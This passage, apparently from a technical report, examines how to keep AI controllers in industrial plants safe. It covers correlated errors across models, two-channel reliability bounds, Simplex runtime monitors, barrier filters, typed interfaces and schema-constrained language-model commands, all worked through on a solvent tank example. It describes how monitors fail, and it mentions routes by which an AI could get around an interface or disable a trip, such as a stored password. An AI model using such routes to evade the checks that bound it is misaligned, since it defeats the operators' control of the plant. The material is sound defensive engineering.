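Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Majority voting among three programs still helped, reducing average failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. With independent failures, the average trio would have failed on less than one test in the million.

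Language models also share errors when they answer questions directly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, compared with the 0.003% expected if their errors had been independent and each model had been right only half the time.

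Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Some of this agreement may come from faulty questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) raises the same possibility about its own small sample.

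These results come from exam questions, so they do not provide a common-cause fraction for two AI trips. A trip designer needs to know how often the second model fails when the first one does, but the 87% figure covers only models that have already failed. The results are still good reason not to assume by default that models with similar training data fail independently. Two models from different suppliers may be safer than one, but the plant cannot multiply their failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail.

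A modest test also cannot establish that two versions are independent. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would overstate the reliability of a three-version system by a factor of more than 300.

### A complex channel and a simple one

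Littlewood and Rushby found a kind of pair of systems for which multiplying probabilities is valid. The idea grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain, where a computerised protection system with about 100,000 lines of code works alongside a much simpler hard-wired one. The simple system could conceivably be free of faults, which nobody could plausibly claim of the large program.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B, and suppose that either can make the plant safe alone. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a demand, and p_B the probability that B has any design fault that could ever make it fail. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about its design, the same on every demand, so a failure of A on one demand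 reveals nothing about it once p_A and p_B are known. It follows that

probability that the pair fails ≤ p_A × p_B.

If the AI fails to stop 1 fill in 1,000, and engineers see a 1% chance that the simple trip's design is flawed, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or at most 1 overflow in 100,000 fills.

The 1% is the chance that the trip's design can fail at all, whereas a PFD is the probability that it fails on a given demand. If the trip were known to fail on 1% of demands, those failures might fall on the same hard fills as the AI's, and multiplying the two failure rates would be wrong. The bound is also an average over two possibilities, a 99% chance that the trip's design never fails and a 1% chance that it gives no protection when the AI fails. If a company installs the same trip on a hundred tanks, the same possibility holds for all of them.

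The calculation needs several conditions:

- The AI's failure rate must come from tests that represent real operation. After retraining, p_A is unknown until the plant has tested the new version.
- The trip must be simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable. A single failure caused by its design destroys the claim, and the plant must then replace the channel.
- The AI must have no way to change or disable the trip.
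- Engineers must account for hardware separately. If the trip's level switch has the PFD of 0.0088 calculated earlier, and fails for reasons unrelated to the AI, the bound rises to 0.001 × (0.01 + 0.0088), nearly twice as high.

Assessors must also allow for faults common to both channels, such as a shared sensor or a misunderstood requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a term C for these faults and suggest 0.00001 as a cautious value when the channels share almost nothing. The bound on the tank then becomes 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 fills. If the AI and the trip read the same gauge, C would be much larger and could outweigh the product. Very small values of C also call for caution. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

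The simple channel can also fail by stopping a safe fill, which is called a false trip. Adding a channel makes missed interventions rarer but can make false trips more common, because either channel can stop the process. If each wrongly stops 1 fill in 1,000, together they wrongly stop about 2 in 1,000. A reliable AI doesn't prevent this, since the simple channel can stop a fill even when the AI is correct. Engineers therefore need a separate claim about false trips. That claim is easier to test, because every ordinary fill is a trial. For example, 3,000 fills without a false trip support a rate below 1 in 1,000.

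### AI-written proofs

Littlewood and Rushby list formal proof among the evidence that can reduce doubt about a simple channel. A program verifies every step of a machine-checked proof, so the proof is equally sound whether a person or an AI wrote it. AI models that write such proofs could therefore make verified trips cheaper without weakening this part of the evidence.

A proof shows only that the code meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the trip to close the inlet when the level reaches 11.90 m. An AI could write code that provably does this, but the tank would still overflow at full inflow because the level rises another 0.15 m while the valve closes. A stuck gauge would also cause an overflow unless the specification covered that fault. Littlewood and Rushby therefore distinguish perfection, meaning the absence of dangerous failures, from having a valid proof.

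Experience in aviation suggests that wrong specifications are a larger problem than failures to meet them. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. The failures came from the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aircraft makers achieved this record mainly with code reviews, static analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive. If the same pattern holds for plant trips, AI-written proofs would do more to cut the cost of verification than to prevent accidents.

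How much a proof improves the tank's bound depends on where the 1% doubt comes from. If 0.8% concerns the specification and 0.2% the code, a flawless proof removes only the 0.2%, and the bound improves from 1 overflow in 100,000 fills to 1 in 125,000. This split is a judgement, and Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

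An AI that also writes the specification adds a further risk. Ron and colleagues traced many of their agents' shared failures to difficult or ambiguous passages in the specification. An agent that misreads such a passage while turning it into a formal requirement can then write matching code and a valid proof, and the proof will pass the checker. Someone who knows the plant therefore has to check the formal requirement against the physical process, including the valve's closing time and the ways in which the gauge can fail. This check is manageable for a trip with one limit and one valve, but it will become harder if easily produced proofs encourage engineers to build more complicated trips.

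## What can be proved about runtime monitors

A trip protects a plant by stopping it, but operators often prefer to keep running under a simpler controller. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s so that factories could change their control software without halting production. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives the example of a line manager who refused a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had shut the process down.

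Running old and new programs side by side and taking a majority vote does not solve this problem. The new version has no effect until it runs on most of the copies, and from then on those copies control the plant, even when they share a bug. Voting is even weaker with learned components, because they tend to share faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) presents the architecture as a response to that weakness, since it pairs two different kinds of program. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) reports that engineers have applied it to deep learning.

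### One control cycle

Simplex combines an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe, with a simpler fallback controller that engineers have verified. A decision module determines which of the two controls the plant. On the solvent tank, the AI is the advanced controller, and the fallback simply closes the inlet valve. One cycle has four steps:

1. The decision module receives the measured state of the plant and the AI's proposed command.
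2. It predicts the state that the plant would reach by the next cycle under that command.
3. It checks whether the fallback could still keep the plant within its limits from there.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it sends the fallback's command instead.

These steps do not establish that the AI's command is good. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) contrasts control commands with sorting. Checking that a list is in order is easy, so an unverified fast sorter is safe to use if a slow, verified one is ready to redo the job. Control commands often have no such test, but a possibly wrong command is safe to run if the fallback can still recover afterwards, and the decision module can test for that. In Sha's practical example, the Boeing 777, the newer flight-control software is meant to keep the aircraft within the range that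 a secondary controller, derived from the 747's, can handle.

Aviation has a standard for this kind of design, F3269-21, written with unmanned aircraft in mind. The standard, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM International, 2021), requires four trusted parts around the untrusted function.

| Part | Task | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks that data are valid and consistent | Rejects a reading of 40 m, or one that stays still while the tank fills |
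| Safety monitor | Compares behaviour with a trigger threshold | Compares the level with 11.75 m |
| Switch | Passes on the output of exactly one source | Connects either the AI or the fallback to the valve |
| Recovery function | Keeps the system within its bounds | Closes the valve |

ASTM distinguishes the trigger threshold from the predefined bounds, which the system must never cross. For the tank, the bound is 12.00 m. Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. They may use the arrangement only in conditions that both a monitor and a recovery function cover.

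### Within the limits but beyond rescue

A monitor's threshold has to come before the limit it protects, because a plant can be within its limits and already certain to break them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit the wall, but braking can no longer prevent the crash.

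Their definitions make this precise. The constraint set contains every state that is within the limits at that moment. A set is invariant under a controller if a plant that starts inside the set never leaves it while that controller is in charge. The safe set is a part of the constraint set that is invariant under the fallback. If x is the state of the plant and S is the safe set, then with the fallback in control,

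if x(t₀) is in S, x(t) is in S for every t ≥ t₀.

The state of the tank includes both the level L and the inflow q, because an open valve goes on admitting liquid while it closes. From an inflow of q, closing takes 120q seconds and admits another 60q² cubic metres, which raises the level by 0.6q² metres. The fallback can therefore prevent an overflow whenever

h(L, q) = 12 − L − 0.6q² ≥ 0.

At full inflow, the safe set includes only levels up to 11.85 m. A tank at 11.90 m is always in the constraint set, but it is in the safe set only if the inflow is below about 0.4 cubic metres per second.

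No controller could do better on this tank than closing the valve at full speed, so this is the largest safe set possible. In a complicated plant, engineers can usually prove safety only for a smaller set, which restricts the AI more than the equipment requires. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) identifies this as the main limitation of Simplex and reduces it by switching among several fallback controllers.

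### When the tank's monitor must act

The monitor checks the tank every 10 seconds. At full inflow, 5 cubic metres enter between checks and another 15 enter while the valve closes. Together they raise the level by 0.20 m, so the monitor must act by a true level of 11.80 m. The gauge may read 0.05 m too low, so the threshold is a reading of 11.75 m.

In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 11.75 m when the true level is 11.80 m. The monitor lets the AI continue, and by the next check the level is 11.85 m. The monitor then closes the valve, and the liquid stops exactly at the rim, so a real design would add a margin.

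Now suppose that the valve is worn and takes 120 seconds to close. It admits 30 cubic metres instead of 15 while closing, enough to raise the level from 11.85 m to 12.15 m. That is 0.15 m above the top of the tank, so 15 cubic metres overflow, although the monitor's code is correct and the gauge is within its tolerance.

A fixed threshold also stops some fills earlier than necessary. If the AI has slowed the inflow to half and proposes to keep it there, the monitor could safely wait for a reading of 11.88 m, but it would need a trustworthy measurement of the inflow, and engineers would have more logic to verify.

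### Barrier functions and filters

The function h above is an example of a barrier function, which is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. To keep the plant inside, the controller must satisfy

dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A common choice is α(h) = kh, with k a positive constant. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. As it approaches zero, it has to fall more slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all.

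The inequality is useful only if the equipment can always satisfy it. If u is the rate at which the valve changes the inflow, then on the tank

dh/dt = −0.01q − 1.2qu.

Closing the valve at full speed (u = −1/120) makes dh/dt zero, so a suitable command always exists. A barrier based on the level alone would not work, because its rate of change would not depend on the valve's speed.

Designers can use this inequality to build a filter that changes the AI's command as little as possible. At each moment, the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the AI's, so a command that already satisfies the inequality passes through unchanged. If k is 0.01 per second and the AI keeps the valve fully open, the filter first intervenes at 11.35 m, ignoring gauge error and delay. At 11.45 m, it closes the valve at one-fifth of full speed. If k is 0.05, the filter first intervenes at 11.75 m and then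 acts more sharply. With one decision every 10 seconds, k must stay below about 0.1, or a single step could carry the tank past the edge.

A switch to the fallback is easier to verify than a filter, but it is abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues warn that switching can cause chattering, in which control jumps back and forth and wears out the actuators. They recommend filters for smoother action. Jäger and colleagues associate chattering with filters instead. A filter may overcorrect at every step if its time step is too long, so either design can chatter, and engineers should test for this on the actual valve.

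Filters also need more computation. The tank's filter reduces to a single formula, but a filter for a larger plant may have to solve an optimisation problem in every cycle. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback controller for cycles when the filter finds no solution. But a filter lets the AI keep partial control near the limit, which matters for a process that tolerates small corrections better than interruptions.

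Barrier functions can also determine when to switch to the fallback. Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, predict the value of h one control period ahead and subtract the largest possible prediction error. If the result is zero or less, the fallback takes over. This calculation is fast enough to run in every cycle because the harder step, finding h, is done at the design stage.

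### Controllers as black boxes

These checks need only the proposed command and a model of the plant, so engineers can replace or retrain the AI without repeating the proof. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that lets outside users run their own code on its robots, relies on this property. Its operators use a barrier filter that alters only the commands that would make robots collide, instead of trying to verify each user's program.

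If the safe set is too complicated to describe with a formula, the monitor can simulate one step under the AI's command and then the fallback taking over. If the simulated plant stays within its limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, the command may pass. For the tank, the monitor would simulate 10 seconds at the proposed inflow, then simulate closing the valve, and check that the level never exceeds 12.00 m.

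Hobbs and colleagues explain that even the fallback can be a black box. A neural network might propose a recovery path in each cycle, and the monitor would simulate that path and store it if the simulation shows no violation. If the network later fails to propose an acceptable path, the plant follows the last one stored. This design relies on the simulator instead of the network for safety. A simulator that checks only separate moments can miss a brief violation between them, and its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

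*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for physical systems that use large general-purpose models. The approach suits these systems because nobody can verify such a model directly. But a monitor enforces only the limits engineers have written down, so the level monitor will not intervene if the AI fills the tank with the wrong solvent.

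### The theorem and its assumptions

Damare and colleagues state the central theorem, which covers a switch that hands control to the fallback whenever the AI's command could make the plant unsafe during the next control period, or cause it to end that period in a state from which the fallback cannot recover. If the plant starts in a recoverable state, this rule keeps it safe indefinitely.

The proof goes one cycle at a time, starting with the plant in the safe set. The decision module passes the AI's command only if it has established that the plant will stay within its limits and be in the safe set at the next cycle. If the module rejects the command, the fallback takes over and keeps the plant in the safe set. The plant is in the safe set at the next cycle in both cases, so the same argument applies again. The proof uses no facts about the AI, so it holds even if bad retraining has ruined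 the model or an attacker controls it.

It does rely on assumptions about the plant, the first being that the model of the plant is correct. The worn valve violated this assumption. Engineers can allow for a known range of error by proving safety for the worst case. For a valve that takes from 60 to 120 seconds, the threshold falls to 11.60 m, which reduces usable capacity by 15 cubic metres. A power grid is harder to model because its structure changes. When a line disconnects, power takes other routes and the earlier model no longer describes the network. Damare and colleagues simulated a microgrid, a small local network that can run with or without a connection to the main grid. Their model represents changes in demand only through the power set points.

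The monitor also needs accurate information about the plant's state. If the gauge sticks at 9 m during a fill at full inflow, the monitor calculates that h is 2.85 in every cycle, and the tank overflows ten minutes later. Sha and colleagues explicitly assumed that engineers could observe and control the plant's states. An input manager could detect that the reading has not changed while liquid is entering, if it has a separate flow measurement. In NIST's example of a blackout that began with a communication fault, operators could no longer observe the grid, and a monitor that used the same network would have lost that information too.

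Timing matters because each missed check at full inflow adds another 5 cubic metres. If the AI and the monitor share a processor, a long calculation by the AI could delay the monitor. Sha wants engineers to verify three properties, and the first two address this problem. The simple component must run on time, faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt it, and it must work correctly despite every fault the design allows for. On a grid, losing a large generator changes the frequency within seconds. A monitor that checks every 10 seconds might prevent a line from slowly overheating, but the frequency change needs faster protection.

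The actuators must also work. If the inlet valve jams open, neither the AI nor the fallback can stop the flow. On a grid, a circuit breaker may fail to open, or a generator that the fallback relies on may already be at full output.

The last assumption, that the fallback is safe to start from the plant's present state, is the hardest to meet for infrastructure that must keep running. Brat and Pai (2023), in *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, recommend verifying the fallback from every viable state in which the monitor might call on it. Closing the inlet passes this test for the solvent tank, but a tank that supplies a town would eventually run dry, whatever its starting level. The town's tank needs a fallback that matches inflow to demand.

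Disconnecting part of a grid can spread the failure. Suppose three identical parallel lines, each able to carry 100 megawatts, carry 240 in total, or 80 each. If the monitor disconnects one because of a suspected fault, the other two have to carry 120 each, and their own protection may disconnect them too. This fallback is safe only if the three lines carry at most 200 megawatts in total beforehand, so the monitor would have to stop the AI from loading them beyond that. Even then, the fallback works only once, because a second disconnection could put all 200 megawatts on the last line. To be safe repeatedly, it also has to reduce demand by cutting off some customers.

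### How good the AI still has to be

The quality of the AI still matters even when the theorem applies. ASTM allows runtime assurance to replace conventional assurance of the untrusted function or to be combined with it, but advises against using a monitor to compensate for poor design. Brat and Pai are stricter and keep every existing obligation to assure that function.

The stricter position is more convincing for a plant, because the assumptions will sometimes fail. Suppose the inlet valve fails to close 1 in 100 times when the monitor signals it to, and the tank has no other protection. If the monitor has to intervene once in ten years, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. If it has to intervene every month, the tank overflows about once in 8 years, even though the proof is equally valid in both cases.

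A monitor adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to attack, so Hobbs and colleagues advise against one if a simple controller can do the whole job. By that test, the example tank needs neither an AI nor a monitor, since a few lines of fixed logic can fill it. The case for a monitor is stronger where a complex controller does something a simple one cannot.

### Monitors compared with trips

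Runtime monitors and safety trips are both simple devices that work without information about the AI's internals. They differ in when they act, what happens afterwards and how much equipment they share with the controller.

| | Runtime monitor | Safety trip |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | While the fallback can still recover | When the process crosses a fixed limit |
| What happens next | Can return control to the AI | Usually keeps the process stopped until someone resets it |
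| Sensors and actuators | Often the same as the AI's | Its own |
| Main evidence | A proof based on a plant model | Failure rates, tests and independence |

Returning control is useful for a plant that has to keep running, but the monitor should not do it too soon. Damare and colleagues wait until the plant is likely to stay safe for several control periods. On the tank, requiring ten periods would mean waiting until the level fell below 11.50 m. The proof holds whatever the timing, because the fallback can take over again. But the fault that caused the first intervention may still be there, so the timing affects how often the valve has to work.

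Shared equipment limits how much credit a monitor can receive in layers of protection analysis. Even a rigorously proved monitor is subject to the same rules as an AI alarm that shares the controller's gauge or runs in the basic control system. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) points out that a Simplex arrangement does not by itself qualify for a safety integrity level or establish independence. The safety case also has to examine shared sensors, power, processors and timing.

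Some industries require more separation than a typical monitor provides. Canadian nuclear regulation requires plants to separate safety systems completely from control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*. A monitor that takes over the AI's own valve would not meet that requirement. In aviation, the monitor may share more equipment. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues explain in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that a monitor can lower the assurance level required of the complex function, but must itself meet the highest level that the function would have needed.

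A plant can use both devices if it sets their thresholds together. Suppose the tank's trip has its own gauge, also accurate to 0.05 m, and an emergency valve that closes in 5 seconds. The plant can then safely set the trip at a reading of 11.90 m. A monitor set at 11.75 m may let the level reach 12.00 m before the ordinary valve has closed, so it would often set off the trip during the recovery. Lowering the monitor's threshold to 11.60 m keeps the level at or below 11.85 m and reserves the trip for when the monitor fails. If the ordinary valve jams open or the AI's gauge sticks, the trip can still stop the inflow because it uses neither.

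## What typed interfaces can rule out

The tank's monitor works only if the numbers it receives mean what its designers expected. Suppose the interface to the inlet valve expects an inflow between 0 and 1,800 cubic metres per hour, which equals 0 to 0.5 cubic metres per second. To request 0.3 cubic metres per second, the AI sends the number 0.3. The interface reads this as 0.3 cubic metres per hour, accepts it as within range and almost shuts the valve, making the inflow 3,600 times too small. If the tank feeds the town, a full tank runs dry in about 40 minutes, and a monitor that checks only for overfilling won't detect the problem.

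A typed interface can reject this message if it declares the unit as well as the range. Each row of the table adds one declaration to those above it.

| Declaration | Message it rejects | When the check happens | Bad message that still passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | The word "full" in place of a number | Before operation | 0.3, meant as cubic metres per second |
| Unit | 0.3 cubic metres per second | Before operation if one compiler checks both programs, otherwise on arrival | 5,000 cubic metres per hour |
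| Range | 5,000 cubic metres per hour | Mostly on arrival | Full inflow, based on a ten-minute-old reading |
| Time stamp and expiry | A command based on an old reading | On arrival | "Open", delivered after a later "close" |
| Order | "Open", delivered after a later "close" | Mostly on arrival | Full inflow at 11.90 m |
| Contract | Full inflow at 11.90 m | On arrival, with a proof beforehand | Full inflow at 11.90 m while the gauge is stuck at 9 m |

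A check before operation covers every future message. If a check on arrival rejects a message to a valve, the valve gets no new command, so engineers also have to decide what it does next.

### Data types and units

Most programmable logic controllers follow the standard IEC 61131-3, whose current edition is IEC's *Programmable controllers* (2025). The standard defines elementary types, such as BOOL for true or false, INT for whole numbers and REAL for numbers with fractions, and rules for converting between them. According to *PLC-BinX* (2026), the CODESYS programming system checks these types when it generates the code, before anyone loads it into the controller. But levels, flows and temperatures can all be REAL, so a program that sends the valve the level instead of the inflow passes the check.

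Unit types close this gap. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) describes a small programming language in which every quantity has a unit. Adding metres to feet is an error unless the programmer asks for a conversion, which the language allows only between units of the same dimension, such as two units of length. Checking dimensions alone would not protect the tank, because cubic metres per second and cubic metres per hour have the same dimension, volume divided by time. Allen cites a 2017 survey that found unit inconsistencies in 11% of 213 open-source robotics systems.

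The conversion factors can be wrong too. Allen's checker catches declarations that contradict each other, such as a yard of 3 feet, a foot of 0.3048 m and a yard of 0.9 m. But if the only declaration about hours is that each has 360 seconds, the checker finds no contradiction, and conversions between the tank's two flow units are wrong by a factor of ten.

Correct units also do not make a formula correct. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) gives an example in which a compiler accepts force minus mass times acceleration and rejects force minus mass times velocity, but evidence that the physical law applies has to come from elsewhere. The tank's barrier function, 12 − L − 0.6q², is right for a valve that closes in 60 seconds. For the worn valve, which takes 120 seconds, the coefficient should be 1.2 instead of 0.6, but both have the same unit, so a unit check would not catch the error.

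Type checking also can't confirm that a neural network's output has the right unit, because the network usually outputs a bare number and ordinary code attaches the unit. If the network was trained on flows in cubic metres per second but the code labels its output as cubic metres per hour, the type checker accepts the result. Engineers still have to test that label, for example by comparing commanded flows with flow meter readings.

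### Units and ranges in plant equipment

Plants combine equipment from many makers, so often no single compiler can check both ends of a connection. OPC UA, the OPC Foundation's widely used standard for exchanging plant data, instead attaches a description to each value. It defines fields for the unit, the range the instrument can return and the range expected in normal operation. A server that changes the unit or the normal range must set a flag to signal that receiving programs should read the description again.

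These descriptions help only if the receiving program uses them. The unit is optional in the basic type of measured value, although the OPC Foundation strongly advises including it and some stricter types require it. Each server can accept, reject or trim a number outside the normal range. OPC UA represents an unknown limit as "not a number". In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, nothing is greater than "not a number", so a program that rejects values above an unknown limit would reject nothing.

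IEC 61850, the corresponding standard for electrical substations, comes closer to modelling the equipment itself. Its circuit breaker model includes the breaker's position, with a quality flag and a time stamp. The standard can also require a client to select a breaker before operating it, so that a single stray message can't operate the breaker.

Inside a controller, engineers can declare a subrange type, such as a whole number from 0 to 10,000. Beckhoff's *Subrange Types* specifies that these types hold only whole numbers, so an inflow of 0 to 0.5 cubic metres per second would have to be expressed as 0 to 500 litres per second. According to CODESYS's *SA0008*, the compiler checks the range only when a program assigns a constant. The AI's command is a variable, so it needs the optional runtime range check that both suppliers provide.

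Beckhoff's sample code for that check replaces an out-of-range value with the nearest limit. On the tank, this would turn a request for 5,000 cubic metres per hour into full inflow. Rejecting the request is better, but if the valve then stays where it is and is already fully open, the tank keeps filling. The interface therefore needs a substitute command, which can be the one the fallback controller would send.

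### Old and misordered messages

At full inflow, every extra 10 seconds of permitted age uses up another 0.05 m of margin. The time stamp has to come from the gauge reading, because if the AI stamps the command on sending, a command based on a ten-minute-old reading looks new. Even a correct time stamp doesn't reveal a stuck gauge, which can attach a fresh time to the same wrong level.

If messages are numbered, the interface can refuse any number lower than the last one it accepted, so it can reject a delayed "open" that arrives after a later "close". IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025) standardises a safety layer for OPC UA that combines several such checks. According to the OPC Foundation, the message number helps to detect repeated, missing, inserted and misordered messages. A timeout detects delays, identifiers detect wrongly addressed messages, and an integrity check detects corrupted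 data.

IEC intends this layer only for safety devices, so an AI component would not normally use it, but designers can build the same checks into the component's interface. Some programming languages can also use session types to check the order of messages before a program runs. This check rejects a program written to send "open" at the wrong point in a sequence, but it cannot stop a network from delaying a message.

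### Contracts that include the state of the plant

A request for 1,800 cubic metres per hour when the tank level is 11.90 m can have the right type, unit, range, age and order and still make the tank overflow. The main limit of typed interfaces is that a type describes only the form of a message, and most hazards depend on the situation in which the message arrives.

Designers can move some of that situation into the interface by writing a contract that refers to the level. Let q be the current or the requested inflow, whichever is larger, in cubic metres per second. The interface accepts the request only if

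gauge reading + 0.05 + 0.1q + 0.6q² ≤ 12.

The 0.05 covers the gauge's error, 0.1q is the rise before the next decision, and 0.6q² is the rise while the valve closes. The permitted range now shrinks as the tank fills.

| Gauge reading | Highest permitted inflow, cubic metres per hour |
|---|---|
| Up to 11.75 m | 1,800 |
| 11.80 m | 1,520 |
| 11.85 m | 1,200 |
| 11.90 m | 780 |
| 11.95 m | 0 |

If the valve is already open too far, the interface has to close it. The typed interface is then a runtime monitor, with the same threshold as the one designed earlier, 11.75 m at full inflow.

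A richer contract also depends on the gauge, as the monitor does, whereas a fixed range of 0 to 1,800 does not. The richer contract excludes more of the AI's errors only if the estimate of the plant's state is reliable.

Zheng and colleagues propose that interfaces should carry information about the quality of that estimate, including its uncertainty, origin and period of validity, and that components should report "unknown" when their assumptions fail. On the solvent tank, a gauge whose reading conflicted with the flow meter's could report "unknown", and the contract would then permit no inflow.

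### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Contracts also let engineers reason about a whole system, by showing that each component's assumptions follow from another component's guarantee or from a fact about the site. The tank needs three contracts:

- The gauge guarantees a reading within 0.05 m of the true level, assuming regular calibration.
- The valve guarantees to close from fully open within 60 seconds, assuming that it has power.
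- The interface guarantees that the level stays at or below 12.00 m, assuming that it starts from a recoverable state, the gauge and valve meet their guarantees, and its checks run on time.

Retraining the AI doesn't affect this argument, just as it doesn't affect the monitor's proof. If operators replace the valve, they only need to check that the new one also closes within 60 seconds. But each guarantee holds only while its assumptions do, as with the worn valve, so operators have to keep checking those assumptions, for example by timing how long the valve takes to close.

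Layered protection contains similar contracts, although engineers seldom call them that. For example, the trip's average probability of failure on demand (PFD) is meant for less than one demand a year, so someone has to guarantee that the AI will not cause demands more often than that. For a learned model, the evidence for that guarantee comes mainly from testing.

Engineers can try to prove before operation that the interface's own program meets its contract. *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), a verification tool for controller programs, supports REAL numbers in programs written in the language structured text, but not in those drawn as ladder diagrams, which resemble wiring diagrams. The tool could therefore check the level formula only if the formula were written in structured text or used whole numbers.

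### Limiting what an agent can do

Designers can also restrict which commands exist. An agent with a general command for writing plant data might be able to change the trip's settings. If it can only read the level, request an inflow and call an operator, the worst it can do directly is overfill or underfill the tank.

A typed interface may contribute most to layered protection by giving the AI no command that disables the safety trip, because the trip counts as a protection layer only if the AI cannot disable it. Engineers can check the list of commands before operation, without knowing anything about the model. They also have to look for routes around the interface, such as a stored password that would let the AI into the engineering software.

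An agent with read-only access cannot send commands to the plant, so it can affect the process only through the people who read its advice. One-way export enforces the same restriction in hardware. A data diode carries measurements out of the plant network but has no physical path for messages back in, so even an attacker who controls the agent cannot send a command over that link. These restrictions suit forecasting and maintenance advice, but not a learned controller, which has to send commands.

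### Making a language model follow a schema

A language-model agent produces text, which has to become one of the permitted commands. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing anything else. The model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how software intervenes in this process:

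1. Engineers write a schema that lists the fields of a command and their permitted values.
2. Software converts the schema into a state machine, which keeps track of how much of a valid command the model has written.
3. For each state, the software works out in advance which tokens could continue a valid command.
4. As the model writes, the software blocks all other tokens, and the model chooses from the rest.

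*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that this method never leaves the permitted language, but also shows that blocking tokens one at a time can distort the model's choices. In an invented example, a model starts a command with "raise" 60% of the time and "lower" 40%. After "raise" it would write "alarm" 90% of the time and "inflow" 10%, and after "lower" it would always write "inflow".

If the schema has no alarm command, "inflow" is the only word the software allows after "raise". The agent then requests more inflow 60% of the time, up from 6%, mostly in cases where it would have raised an alarm. Discarding invalid commands and trying again would produce "raise inflow" only 13% of the time (6 out of 46). A schema for a plant should therefore always include a way to report a problem or decline to act. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a related problem, in which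 an active schema can prevent a model from calling its tools.

A schema can hide a unit error. If it requires every flow to end in "cubic metres per hour", a model that calculates 0.3 cubic metres per second may write "0.3 cubic metres per hour", because the software blocks the correct unit. Letting the model choose among several units and converting the value afterwards avoids this.

Names cause a similar problem because a schema that accepts any valve name also accepts the name of a valve that doesn't exist. In *Decode-Time Grammars*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) rebuild the rules as the model writes, using a current list of available names and options. The list may change before the model finishes, a case that *From Grammar Deltas to Token Masks* (2026) studies, so the plant should check the command again when it arrives. A response can also fit its schema and be false, as *Complex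 Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. For example, the model can choose the wrong valve from a correct list.

### A chain of probabilistic contracts

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) extends contracts to whole language-model agents. Its example is a robot in a care home, but the three layers are easy to apply to the tank.

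| Layer | When it checks | Question on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| User | Before the agent observes the plant | May this person order a fill, and does the plan match the order? |
| Operational | Once current measurements are available | Are the gauge and valve fit for use, and may the agent act alone? |
| Functional | Throughout the action | Does the level leave enough room for the valve to close? |

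Each layer relies on the previous layer's guarantee, and each guarantee holds only with some probability. The operational layer also sets which tools the agent may use and how long it may work before a checkpoint, so a failed sensor can reduce the agent's authority.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that at least three layers are needed because the necessary information becomes available at three different times. This is a good reason to check at each of those times, but a weaker reason to require three separate layers, since they count a single program that does all three checks as three hidden layers.

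The agent is safe only if all three guarantees hold:

P(safe) = P(user) × P(operational, given user) × P(functional, given both).

The agent needs all three contracts to hold, whereas layered protection needs only one working layer to stop the accident. With the illustrative success probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, and independent failures, all three contracts hold 78.7% of the time. Three independent protection layers with the same failure probabilities would all fail 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.04% of the time. An engineer who treated the contracts as protection layers would greatly overstate the agent's safety.

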